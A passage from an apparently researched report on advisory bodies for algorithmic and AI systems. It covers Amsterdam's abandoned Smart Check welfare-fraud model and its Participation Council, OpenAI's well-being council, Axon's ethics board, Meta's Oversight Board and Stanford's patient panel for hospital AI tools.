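The model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants by the city's measure, in the third row, but unfair to Dutch applicants by the measure in the last row, because it was wrong more often when it flagged them. The city chose its measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Choosing a measure is a judgement about fairness that people on welfare can make as well as a data scientist can, but neither the city nor the journalists describe the Participation Council taking part in it.

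The city says the pilot ran from April to August 2023, while Lighthouse Reports says the model screened all new applications from June to August. The model screened nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The bias returned in the opposite direction, as the table shows. The journalists also found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a group the city had not checked.

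Some of these differences may be due to chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged one applicant in ten, a 22% gap would mean it wrongly flagged about 88 women and 72 men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. If the model wrongly flagged one in five applicants, chance would be much less likely to produce a 22% gap. This rough calculation helps explain why Open Research Amsterdam calls the bias analysis inconclusive, although the journalists describe the pilot as biased.

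The two accounts also disagree about accuracy. The city says on its website that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms. Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly led to more investigations and was barely better at finding applications that warranted one. The journalists' account is more convincing because they published their code and data, while the city's website gives no figures. But privacy law kept individual records from the journalists, so they had to rely on the city to run their tests, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own results. During the pilot, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications.

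The excess of investigations was probably fixable. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, a far higher share than among ordinary applicants, so a cut-off of 0.56 was too low. Lighthouse Reports thinks the developers could easily have raised it, but has no similarly simple explanation for why the bias reversed.

### How the project ended

Hans de Zwart, a researcher at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences and former head of a digital rights group, had advised the city informally for nearly two years before the pilot. He warned officials that a model corrected for migrants as a whole could still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. In early November 2023 he recommended ending the project because it risked automating unequal treatment and, he argued, the city had not shown that it needed the project enough to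 justify that risk.

Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, announced that he was stopping the pilot, although Paul de Koning, who managed it, wanted about 12 more months of testing. The city required proof that the model would not discriminate unintentionally, so inconclusive results were enough to end the pilot.

A city council committee received the final evaluation in February 2024. (Open Research Amsterdam dates this to February 2023, but the pilot had not begun by then.) Members asked for a technical session, held in March, and on 17 April 2024 they agreed with the alderman's decision. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the project to autumn 2024, but the newsroom's methodology and the other accounts give November 2023.

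### How much the advice achieved

In *Slimme Check*, the city's account, written after the project had ended, Goelzer (2024) writes that "citizen participation played a crucial role". The journalists emphasise that the city continued despite the Participation Council's objections. In both accounts, the developers removed variables because of the council's advice, and the pilot went ahead against that advice. But Goelzer presents the council's request to stop the project as help with designing it.

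Removing variables counts as a changed detail on the four-grade scale. It matters more than better wording on a leaflet because it concerned how the city would judge people. Ending the project would earn the highest grade if the Participation Council had brought it about, but the evidence for that is weak. The alderman acted 20 months after the council's advice, when he had the pilot's results and de Zwart's recommendation. According to the city's account, the politicians' concerns reflected those of the Participation Council, but this agreement doesn't show that one persuaded the other.

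He cited possible discrimination, which was the Participation Council's first objection. If the pilot had shown no bias, the city would probably have continued, even though the objection about proportionality would have been just as strong. The city also put nearly 1,600 applications through the screening, which council members had asked it not to try.

De Koning doubts that the Participation Council would ever have approved the algorithm, and said there was "too much emotion in that group". Advisers are entitled to reject a system's purpose, however much technical work goes into it. But the council stopped engaging with the developers after six months, so it missed the chance to comment on the correction for nationality and the plans for the pilot. Members who knew the welfare system first-hand might well have asked how the model treated parents, which the city never checked.

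The screening remained unfair after the city dropped the model and went back to its caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on bias among its staff but postponed it several times. When the journalists asked van der Vliet about the caseworkers' bias, she said her group had always said the existing system was discriminatory.

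She and other advocates had wanted the city to work on different problems, such as benefits that lag behind the cost of living, constant demands for paperwork, and officials' distrust of clients. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Amsterdam spent an estimated €535,000 on Smart Check before abandoning it. In its account of the project, the city does not mention a replacement like the credit institutions that Denver's planners created.

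### Why the city abolished the Participation Council

By the time the city council made its final decision on Smart Check, the Participation Council no longer existed. On 12 December 2023, about two weeks after the alderman stopped the pilot, the executive proposed abolishing it, and the city council agreed on 24 January 2024. The published decision (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024) explains only that an evaluation had found the participation system was not working properly. There is no evidence of retaliation, though the timing might suggest it. The alderman had just given the group the outcome it wanted on Smart Check, and the ordinance required an evaluation every three years anyway.

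For a year the city consulted client organisations without an ordinance setting out their rights. It then created a successor, the Participation Act Advisory Council, through Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025). The new rules suggest what had gone wrong with the earlier body. They cite experience with it as a reason to relieve members of as much administrative work as possible, and they cover disputes among members at greater length.

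| | Participation Council | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Up to 15 | 6 to 12 |
| Who proposes new members | The Participation Council | The executive for the first group, then a committee with half its seats for members |
| Who chairs internal meetings | Someone the members choose | An outsider the executive chooses |
| Time to give advice | Four weeks, with one extension of up to four | Six weeks, with one extension of up to four |
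| Force of the advice | The executive must weigh it | The executive must weigh it |

City staff now also write up the advice according to the members' wishes. This could help members with little time or experience of official writing, but it leaves the drafting to the city. The new ordinance has no equivalent of the old clause protecting members' position with the welfare department.

In October 2025 the city opened the council to former clients and to people with relevant expertise or ties to clients, to improve the quality of its advice. Gemeente Amsterdam (2025) sets a target of at least six seats for current clients and their organisations, so up to half of a full council could come from outside those groups. Former clients would still know the system firsthand, and experts could narrow the gap in technical knowledge.

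The successor's rules also bar anyone who has served on the Participation Council from joining, with the stated aim of giving other people a turn. As a result, nobody who advised the city against Smart Check can sit on the body that would advise on the next such system, while the city's staff face no similar limit.

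## Advisory bodies created by technology companies

Amsterdam's Participation Council had a legal basis in a city ordinance. A company that sets up an advisory body usually writes the rules itself, and can often ignore the advice without breaking any law. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a council that can only advise. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an ethics board that could also only advise, but its members could speak to the public. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, pays for an Oversight Board that can overrule it on individual posts.

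| | OpenAI's council | Axon's ethics board | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the members | OpenAI | Axon recruited them | Meta picked the first co-chairs, who helped it choose the rest |
| Members | Eight specialists, mostly in psychology and health | 13 specialists in fields such as AI, privacy and policing | 21 specialists from around the world |
| Binding power | None | None | Over individual posts only |
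| Who could publish | No announced right for the council | The members | The Board |
| What refusing advice cost the company | Bad press two months later | Nine resignations and a halted project | A public reply and repeated criticism |

### OpenAI's council and the erotic mode

OpenAI announced its council on well-being and AI on 14 October 2025, after consulting many of the members informally earlier that year. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes the members' job as advising the company, asking questions and helping to define healthy uses of AI. The members include researchers on young people's use of social media and a former paediatrician who ran a health foundation. Press reports count eight members, but a later version of the announcement lists six and doesn't explain the difference. The announcement gives the council no right to publish its advice and does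 not commit OpenAI to answering it.

Members of the council helped OpenAI decide which parental controls to build first and how to word the message that tells parents a teenager may be in distress. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes another feature developed with the council, which will let adults name someone to alert if they may need support. OpenAI is the only source for these examples. These known successes count as changed details on the four-grade scale, though a well-timed alert could matter a great deal to someone in danger.

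Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. He had not warned his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting.

OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026, and every member objected. They argued that users could become emotionally dependent on AI-generated erotica and that minors would find a way to access it. One member mentioned people who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, and warned that OpenAI could create a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council that it meant to go ahead, so these advisers, like the board members in Lusaka, gave their opinion after the decision.

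OpenAI planned to keep minors out of adult mode with software that estimates a user's age, but at one point the software mistook about 12% of minors for adults. Around 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week, so this error rate could have given about 12 million of them adult access, although many would never have asked for erotica. OpenAI told the Journal that its software performed to industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

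### Why OpenAI shelved the feature

OpenAI had planned to launch the erotic mode in the first quarter of 2026. At the start of March it postponed the launch to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users", but still intended to release the feature. It added that internal concerns and technical problems had played a part in the delay. The Journal then reported the council's objections, and on 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. In September there was still no launch date and ChatGPT restricted erotic content, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica.

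Business priorities best explain the timing of OpenAI's decision to shelve ChatGPT's erotic mode. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) notes that OpenAI had closed its Sora video app that same week, and that a planned $1 billion investment from Disney then collapsed. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI pauses ChatGPT erotic mode “indefinitely”* (2026) links the decision to a wider return to core products as competition from Anthropic and Google increased. Given these other cuts, OpenAI might have dropped a controversial side project whatever its advisers thought.

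The age-detection errors help explain why the feature wasn't ready by March, since OpenAI had promised it on condition that minors could not get in. They don't explain as well why it was shelved indefinitely, because engineers can reduce an error rate.

The council's advice did not change OpenAI's mind in January. By March its objections had become public, and employees and investors were also uneasy about the plan. Staff had warned of compulsive use and of users neglecting real relationships, concerns that overlapped with the council's. After shelving the feature, OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a decision, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). That reason is very close to the council's first objection, but OpenAI also faced a growing number of lawsuits over ChatGPT and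 mental health, which gave its lawyers reason to worry about attachment too.

The council was probably one of several influences, and a minor one. As with the end of Smart Check, the outcome matches the advice, but other causes could have produced it.

### Axon's board and the armed drones

Axon's board achieved more. In 2019 the company announced that it would not put face recognition on its body cameras. Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* presents this as the most notable case of Axon following the board's advice. Axon also withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media after the board objected. In both cases the company gave up a product or feature, which is the highest grade of influence. The evidence comes from the board's side, but members credited Axon while resigning in protest, when they had little reason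 to flatter it.

Their service ended in a dispute over an idea of Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith. In a 2019 book, he had proposed putting drones armed with Tasers in schools, according to Fortune (2022). In spring 2022 the board considered a much narrower plan, a pilot in which police would use such a drone only where it might spare them from firing a gun. The board voted 8 to 4 against it. Members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls a responsible pilot would need, and they had begun writing a public report.

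On 2 June, after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon announced a far more ambitious plan to station armed drones in schools and other public places, with AI-powered surveillance to trigger them. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) records that members had "pleaded with the company to pull back" before the announcement. They had warned Axon for years against constant real-time surveillance, and thought the drones had no realistic chance of stopping mass shootings.

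Nine of the 13 members announced their resignations on 6 June. Axon said the same day that it was halting the project (Balsamo, 2022, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*, Associated Press).

Nine members resigned, more than had voted against the pilot. Unless the membership had changed in between, at least one of the nine had supported the pilot or not voted on it. Those who resigned may therefore have objected to the way Axon announced the drone as much as to the drone itself, since the company had promised to consult the board and then bypassed it.

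Smith argued that the Taser drone belonged in a public conversation about school safety, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). He also regretted that members had left before the company could address their technical questions. Barry Friedman, one of the nine who resigned, replied in Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* that Axon had no need to hurry because it could not have produced anything for a couple of years. Friedman has the better argument, because Smith could have held his public debate a few weeks later, with the board's report available.

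Axon faced pressure from social media protests as well as the resignations. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group whose surveillance litigation director had sat on the board, thanked the people who had protested (EFF, 2022). The effects of the protests and the resignations can't be completely separated. But the board's vote and private pleas had both failed, and Axon backed down only after the dispute became public and most of the ethics advisers it had chosen were leaving.

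Axon did not back down permanently. Smith said the company was "pausing work on this project", in a statement quoted by Futurism. According to Reilly in *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, Axon later bought a maker of military drones. The purchase doesn't prove that Axon went back to the school plan, but the nine people most likely to ask about it from the inside had resigned.

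### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, then called Facebook, announced its Oversight Board in 2018, amid anger over hate speech, misused personal data and the removal of legitimate posts. The Board chose its first cases in October 2020. Users can appeal Meta's decisions to remove a post or leave it up, and the Board selects a few cases that raise wider questions. Meta must obey the Board's ruling on the post. The Board also recommends policy changes, which Meta may reject but must respond to publicly within 60 days.

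The Oversight Board's binding power covers very few posts. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2026) counts 558,235 appeals and 65 decisions in 2024, or about one decision for every 8,600 appeals. The Board's recommendations can affect far more people, but Meta decides whether to adopt them.

Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take money back after a ruling it dislikes. Members also serve fixed terms. In May 2026 Meta committed enough to keep the Board running through 2028, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). But Meta decides every few years whether to add more, so the Board has a long-term reason to stay on good terms with it, much as patient organisations do with a drug company they rely on.

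### How much of its advice Meta has carried out

In December 2025, the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* reported that Meta had implemented 75% of the Board's more than 300 recommendations. The annual report gives almost the same figure, 74%, but that also includes recommendations that Meta is working on or says it already follows. The full breakdown, as of 18 August 2025, shows a lower share implemented.

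| Meta's response | Recommendations | Share of 317 |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out, with published evidence | 60 | 19% |
| Partly carried out, with published evidence | 47 | 15% |
| Progress reported | 89 | 28% |
| Reported as done or as existing practice, without published evidence | 47 | 15% |
| Declined | 46 | 15% |
| Omitted or reframed | 26 | 8% |

Published evidence therefore showed that Meta had fully or partly carried out 107 recommendations, about a third of the total. The true number may be higher, since Meta could have made changes without publishing proof. (The first four rows add up to 77%, slightly more than either headline figure, and the table leaves two recommendations unclassified.)

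Meta's more recent figures show that it had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025 (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). In the appendix to that report, Meta classes 21 of 89 recommendations as complete, 49 as in progress and 17 as long term, and says it will give no further updates on the other two. In Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, "complete" can mean that the company carried out only part of a recommendation. Meta's counts cannot be compared directly with the Board's.

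Some of the changes were substantial. Meta used to remove posts that applied the Arabic word "shaheed" (loosely, "martyr") to people it had designated as dangerous. The word led to more removals than any other single word. The Board objected that it has several meanings and is not always praise, and Meta effectively ended the blanket ban. The daily number of posts that contained the word and reached more than 50,000 views then rose by 19.5%. News events may have contributed to the increase, but the policy change matches a specific recommendation by the Board.

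Other recommendations look less successful on closer inspection. After Brazil's 2022 election, the Board asked Meta for a framework to evaluate its work on elections, including public measures. Meta said in June 2025 that it had developed one with eight parts, and the Board welcomed this as a step forward, though it had not yet seen the framework in use. In October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) complained that Meta still published no measures of how well its enforcement worked. Meta had reported how many advertisements it stored and how many accounts it removed, but neither number measures whether the removals were correct.

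### The policy changes of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking partnerships in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful speech. The new rules allowed users to call gay people mentally ill or refer to women as property. Meta's automated systems would stop searching for less severe violations. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said the old approach had led to "too many mistakes and too much censorship", but the company gave no examples or error rates, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025).

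Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US* reports that Meta did not consult the Board. The change was probably the most important to Meta's content policy since the Board began work. The Board's binding power did not help, because it applies to individual posts and not to the rules Meta writes for them.

The Oversight Board responded in April by deciding 11 cases and making 17 recommendations. Its *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* criticised Meta for announcing the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure". The Board asked Meta to assess the changes' effect on human rights and report on its progress every six months. It also overruled Meta on several posts, including three that advocated violence against immigrants and Muslims during the 2024 British riots.

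Later that year Meta did ask for advice about Community Notes, which had replaced fact-checkers in the United States. Under this system, users write notes that add context to posts, and a note appears only if contributors who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta asked only how to decide which other countries should not have the system, not whether dropping the fact-checkers was a good idea.

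In March 2026, the Board answered that it saw some value in the notes but warned of serious risks under repressive governments, around some elections and during conflicts (Oversight Board, *Board Provides Country-Level Factors to Guide Community Notes Rollout*). It also asked to see Meta's criteria every six months, with evidence of how Meta had applied them to each country. Meta's *Community Notes PAO* (2026) classes this as "implementing in part". Meta agreed to keep the Board informed and to consider its criteria, but did not commit to excluding any country.

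In September Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries, including Nicaragua and Venezuela. Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* reports that an international network of fact-checkers said this disregarded the Board's advice. The criticism may be premature, because users cannot see the notes during the tests and fact-checking continues. But Meta has said it will move away from fact-checkers in these countries if it is confident in the notes, and the Board had repeatedly advised against replacing fact-checking with notes.

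Some critics think Meta's change of direction has also affected the Board. Verfassungsblog's *The Meta Oversight Board in the Trump Era* (2025) argues that the April decisions suggest the Board has become more permissive toward harmful or discriminatory speech. In those decisions, a majority let Meta leave up two videos that misgendered transgender people, but a majority also made Meta take down two anti-migrant posts. Members may be acting on their own strong views on free expression rather than deferring to Meta, and there are too few decisions to tell which.

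### Why resignation usually works only once

A company that recruits respected advisers gains credibility from them. If they resign in protest, it loses that credibility and has to explain why people it chose no longer trust it. The loss is greatest when well-known members resign together over an issue the public can easily understand, as they did at Axon. A single quiet resignation over a technical disagreement would probably have changed nothing there.

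When the nine resigned, they also gave up an "unparalleled view" of what police technology companies were making and planning, which they had valued and used to inform lawmakers and campaigners. Axon could wait for the publicity to fade, then work with the four remaining members or recruit new ones. Advisers can threaten to resign more than once, but a company will stop taking the threat seriously if they keep staying.

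A leak has a similar drawback. The leak to the Journal about the January meeting may have helped to stop the erotic mode, but whoever the source was, OpenAI now has a reason to tell its council less about future products.

Advisers can keep putting pressure on a company through publicity for longer when they have a recognised right to publish. The Oversight Board can criticise Meta without giving up its seats or the money already in its trust. In October 2026 its co-chairs accused Meta of wrongly removing the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, and of wrongly restricting advertising accounts that belonged to Brazil's president. They can issue another statement next month. But Meta can get used to repeated criticism. The company has kept reporting activity figures for elections years after the Board asked for something better.

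The activists who stopped the trial in Cambodia could appeal to the prime minister. In these disputes no government stopped the product, so critics had to persuade the company to stop. Persuasion works best when the company needs public approval for the product. School drones could hardly succeed without the trust of parents and schools, but Facebook can lose an argument about election statistics and still keep most of its users.

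### The companies' case for advisers without authority

One reasonable argument for companies keeping the final decision to themselves is speed. A firm may have to fix a dangerous fault within hours, and a body of part-time members cannot meet that quickly. The Oversight Board published many of its early decisions after its 90-day limit, according to Engadget's *Meta’s Oversight Board says the company’s rules are (slowly) changing*. But some of these delays came from negotiations with Meta over which confidential information the Board could publish, and Meta took eight months to give members access to one of its data tools. The disputes at Axon and OpenAI were not emergencies. Axon's drone was years away, and more than five months passed between Altman's announcement and the decision to shelve the erotic mode.

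Confidentiality is a stronger argument. Advisers are most useful while a plan can still change, which is also when the company has most to lose if a competitor hears of it. If every member could publish anything at any time, managers would probably show them only finished products. This justifies protecting designs and business plans, but not keeping the advice itself secret. Axon had let its board prepare a public report on the drone pilot, so a company can evidently share an early idea and still let its advisers publish their conclusions.

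OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* makes the argument about responsibility most clearly. It says the council will advise on products, research and policy while the company "remains accountable for the choices we make". The council's specialists meet only occasionally, do not run the product, and would not normally pay damages if it hurt someone. If they could approve a launch, managers might also use that approval as an excuse when something went wrong.

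This is a sound reason for caution about giving advisers a veto, though research ethics committees have a veto and sponsors are still responsible for their trials. But the argument does not justify keeping advice private and never requiring the company to respond to it. If OpenAI had published the council's objections in January with its reasons for rejecting them, everyone would have known who was responsible for the decision.

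### Specialists and the people affected

All three companies relied mainly on specialists, who have knowledge that most users lack. A psychologist can judge whether research on emotional dependence applies to a chatbot, and a computer scientist can ask how the company measured its 12% error rate. Specialists also tend to have careers outside the company. A law professor could leave Axon's board without losing anything she needed, whereas the farmer on the Thai border board still had to use the unit's clinic.

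But specialists may agree with each other because they have similar training and concerns. OpenAI's council consists largely of people who study mental health and child development, so it's not surprising that they saw danger in an erotic chatbot. Altman had said he wanted to "treat adult users like adults", but the council had no seat for adults who wanted the feature, or for people who had already become too attached to ChatGPT. The two groups might have disagreed sharply. The council's unanimity is much better evidence of what specialists in these fields feared than of what users would have chosen.

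Axon's board insisted that the company's ultimate customer should be the community, not the police. Axon responded by creating a Community Advisory Coalition, in which community leaders comment on its products. The nine board members who resigned predicted that surveillance by the drones would harm communities of colour and others that police already watch too closely. They did not say whether Axon had asked the coalition about the plan, or whether anyone had consulted the pupils and teachers whose schools would have had the armed drones.

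Meta's users have a more regular role, because their appeals supply the Board's cases and anyone can submit comments, of which the Board has received more than 11,000. Comments can explain what a slogan means locally or what happened after a similar post, but commenters have no vote and don't see Meta's confidential answers. Access is also uneven. About 95% of Meta's users live outside the United States, yet a third of the cases submitted in 2024 came from the United States and Canada, and only 3% came from sub-Saharan Africa.

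Specialists and affected people can also notice different problems in the same feature. The OpenAI council's advice on alerts to parents made the messages sound more caring, while a teenager could have told the company what was likely to happen at home after an alert arrived.

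## Stanford's patient panel for hospital AI

Stanford Health Care, a Californian hospital system that treats more than a million patients a year, asks some of those patients about new AI tools before deciding whether to use the tools. Its Patient Partner Panel works much like the patient panels that advise on clinical trials, but its members comment on software instead of protocols. A research group, the Healthcare Ethical Assessment Lab for Artificial Intelligence (HEAL-AI), runs the panel. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, and Danton Char, an anaesthetist and bioethics researcher, direct the lab.

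Stanford Health Policy's *Legal Risks and Rewards of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* reports Mello's argument that AI tools for patient care generally get much less testing than drugs or medical devices, and that one fault can injure many patients. The hospital's own decision about whether to use a tool is therefore an important approval step.

Ten volunteers joined the panel in autumn 2024, according to HEAL-AI's *Patient Partner Panel*. *Engaging Patients in AI Governance* (Mello, Nag and colleagues, 2026) reports that 14 were recruited. The panel probably grew, though the later figure could include people who have left. HEAL-AI says members attend a focus group every couple of months, while Mello and colleagues describe monthly groups. Both can be true if members take turns. For example, if four of ten members attend each month, each member attends every two and a half months on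 average.

### One assessment, from proposal to decision

The hospital reviews proposed AI tools through a process called FURM, for "fair, useful and reliable models", which also covers their financial implications. Some software is exempt. Nigam Shah, the hospital's chief data scientist, gave the example of AI transcription of a Zoom meeting in Becker's Hospital Review's *Stanford wields a 'FURM' test on AI*. HEAL-AI carries out the ethical part of the review and aims to finish within 30 days, according to its *Our Process*.

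The lab first interviews the people proposing the tool about how it works and where it would fit into the hospital's routine. The ethics team gives the patients a plain-English explainer that covers what the tool does, why its proposers think it will be valuable, how well it is known to perform, and what it might change for patients and staff.

Four panel members then join a Zoom call with a moderator from the lab to discuss the tool's ethical problems and how they would like the hospital to resolve them. The lab also interviews the tool's developers, the clinicians planning its introduction and the staff who would use it. It hears from eight to ten people about each tool. If that count includes the four panel members, patients make up 40% to 50% of the total.

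The ethics team looks for common themes in the transcripts and drafts a report. All panel members, including those who missed the call, can read the draft and suggest revisions. A group of AI ethics experts checks whether the report misses any issues and whether its recommendations are strong enough. The lab then sends the final report to the proposers and to the hospital's Data Science Executive Committee, which decides whether the tool goes ahead.

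Letting the whole panel see the draft partly makes up for the focus group's small size. Suppose a tool would cause trouble for one patient in ten, and only those patients would notice. Four patients chosen at random would have a 34% chance of including at least one of them, and 14 would have a 77% chance. The panel is not a random sample, but the larger group still has a better chance of catching the problem. Members can also check whether the ethicists left out or softened anything the members said.

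### What an explainer can and cannot do

Stanford uses the training and the explainers to address the expertise gap. Members had in-person teaching on the fundamentals of AI and can attend further events at the university, but nobody expects them to check the mathematics. The lab wants "to ask–rather than assume–what patients want", for example on consent, or on how a predictive tool should balance false alarms against missed cases.

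Suppose a tool predicts which patients will deteriorate overnight, in a hospital where 20 of 1,000 patients will. At a sensitive setting, it finds 18 of them and wrongly flags 150 others. At a stricter setting, it finds 12 and wrongly flags 30. A data scientist can calculate these numbers, but they aren't enough to decide whether finding six more patients is worth waking another 120 for a blood test. Someone who has spent weeks on a ward may better understand how being woken affects patients. Amsterdam's officials faced a similar choice when they picked a measure of fairness for Smart Check.

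However, patients can only weigh the information in the explainer. If it includes a tool's average accuracy but not its poor results for one group, a newcomer to AI is unlikely to notice. Stanford Health Policy's *Stanford Team Wins PCORI Funding Award to Build Ethical Assessment Process* describes a partial remedy the team has planned, a computer simulation called FairFlow. It estimates how a tool would affect different groups in a particular hospital, including people who would struggle to come in for the extra care the AI suggests. If the explainer included results like these, a panel could make more specific objections.

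Teaching people about AI before asking their opinion can also influence that opinion. A Toronto study, *Exploring patient perspectives on how they can and should be engaged*, gave patients a lesson on AI before its focus groups. The researchers used open-ended questions to reduce the risk of bias, but acknowledged that they could not rule it out. The participants disagreed with one another, which suggests that they had not simply adopted a view from the lesson.

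### What the patients noticed

Mello has said that the patients raised ethical issues and possible solutions the ethicists had not thought of. They also showed that some of the ethicists' assumptions about what patients would want were wrong. Mello and colleagues add that people with long experience of care at the hospital can point out problems in the routines a new tool would become part of. This is plausible, since a patient passes through many departments while most staff see only their own.

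The best-known examples come from STAT's *How Stanford patients help expose ‘fault lines’ in health AI adoption* (2026), a news report on the panel. Stanford Health Policy's *STAT Features Stanford’s Ethical Assessment Lab for AI in Health Care* quotes the report as crediting patients with "reshaping tech decisions from alert fatigue to missed diagnoses and overnight blood draws". Alert fatigue occurs when staff receive so many warnings that they start to ignore them. Stanford Health Policy's summary does not name the tools or describe what the hospital would have done without the patients' advice.

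HEAL-AI's *Resources* includes the lab's sample reports on three tools. RadiRead helps radiologists write reports on scans, and Copilot writes summaries of clinic visits. The third tool predicts whether an appeal of an insurer's refusal to pay would succeed, and drafts the appeal letter. If the lab followed its usual procedure, panel members commented on all three.

The insurance tool shows why their comments could matter. A hospital manager may see it as a way to focus staff time on the appeals most likely to succeed. A patient who knows nothing about machine learning might still ask what happens to people whose appeals have poor odds, and whether anyone will still fight for them.

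On the four-grade scale, the procedure ensures at least that the ethicists record the patients' advice. In Mello's account, patients also change the ethicists' minds, but the ethicists do not make the hospital's decision. If patients did alter decisions about blood draws or alerts, that would count as a changed detail and could spare people discomfort or harm. HEAL-AI also writes that its assessments sometimes help the hospital "say no". Those assessments combine the views of patients, clinicians and experts, so a refusal alone would not show what the panel had contributed.

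### Did the patients slow things down?

After the panel's first year, Mello and colleagues reported that patients provided useful advice "without compromising the timeliness of assessments". Timeliness matters to a hospital with a queue of proposed tools. The claim is believable because the lab trains members in advance and can gather four of them on a video call without recruiting anyone new.

But the people making the claim have a stake in it. Mello and Char run the panel, and their two co-authors, Sudip Nag and Chiquita Tuttle, are patients who sit on it. Including patients as authors helps because they can describe the work firsthand, but the claim still rests on the authors' experience, with no matching set of assessments done without patients for comparison.

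Stanford could produce better evidence with little extra work. It was reviewing AI tools before the panel existed, so it could compare how long assessments took before and after autumn 2024. To measure what patients add, the ethicists could list every problem they see in a tool before they hear from the focus group. Anyone could then compare that list with the final report, and the report with what the hospital did. Researchers who tested patient panels in clinical trials mostly counted how many people enrolled. Hospital patients seldom enrol in an AI tool, so it makes more sense to count changes to the tools and to the plans for using them.

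A good result at Stanford might not hold elsewhere. Mello says most health care organisations lack robust procedures for vetting AI. To help them, HEAL-AI gives away sample reports, templates and interview guides. A smaller hospital could copy these, but it would still need someone to write accurate explainers and run the discussions.

### Volunteers the hospital already knew

The lab recruited the panel from Stanford's Patient and Family Partnership Program, an existing volunteer scheme. Members differ in health conditions, disability, race, age, profession and whether they have been patients or carers. HEAL-AI's description does not mention income or first language, although both could affect how someone fares with an automated system. STAT describes one member, Eric Gries, as "handpicked by Stanford". He cared for his wife before and after her heart transplant, then for his brother-in-law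 after his.

Experience like that is hard to find, and the volunteer scheme is a sensible place to look. But people who volunteer for a hospital probably think more highly of the hospital than patients who left after a bad experience. Members are also current or former patients, so some may share the worry of the farmer on the Thai border board, who needed the clinic he was advising. Patients in California may find it easier to go elsewhere for care, though a family that depends on one transplant team might not.

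Some members are veteran computer scientists, and others had never studied AI before they joined. The computer scientists can question performance figures that most patients couldn't assess. But in a group of four, one confident specialist could easily decide what everyone discusses, so the moderator needs to encourage the others to speak.

The lab pays members for their time, which makes it easier for people without spare income to take part, but pay solves only part of the problem. *Perspective on patient and non-academic partner engagement for the responsible integration*, a paper on health chatbots, argues that patients often lack the lasting resources and agency to take part properly, and that researchers and technologists tend to hold more power than patients unless the patients are privileged themselves. Someone who is very ill, or caring for a relative day and night, may be unable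 to join a call however much the lab pays.

Patients can also form their own groups, such as the Light Collective, which teaches people about the technology that affects their care. One of its founders told the health policy podcast Tradeoffs (2024) that in 2022 people began inviting her to meetings about AI as the patient on the panel. A group like hers can choose its own members and teachers, but it would need a hospital's permission to see a tool before the hospital introduced it. Stanford's panel members routinely see tools at that stage.

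### Advice that passes through the ethicists

The panel usually sees a tool while the hospital can still reject it, which is earlier than OpenAI's council saw the erotic mode. Sometimes a pilot is already running, and the lab interviews staff who are using the tool. By then, patients may have been exposed to it, and its supporters will be more committed to keeping it.

Members advise the lab, which then advises the committee. The ethicists can turn a rambling conversation into a recommendation that managers can act on, but they also choose which remarks to include. Members may suggest revisions to the draft, but the process, as HEAL-AI describes it, does not require the ethicists to accept them. It ends with the delivery of the report, and the committee does not have to tell the panel what it decided.

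The lab also has two roles that can conflict. It coaches the proposers to make "the strongest possible case" that their plan will deliver good care and minimise risks, and it warns the committee when the risks seem to outweigh the benefits. Coaching is a reasonable way to repair a flawed plan, but a lab that has spent weeks helping a team improve its proposal may find it harder to recommend rejection.

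Its funding provides some independence. The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute awarded the project $1 million, and Stanford Impact Labs' *Healthcare AI* lists a further investment from the university's programme. But the hospital is also a partner and contributed funding, and Shah, its chief data scientist, helped develop the programme.

### British arrangements for medical AI research

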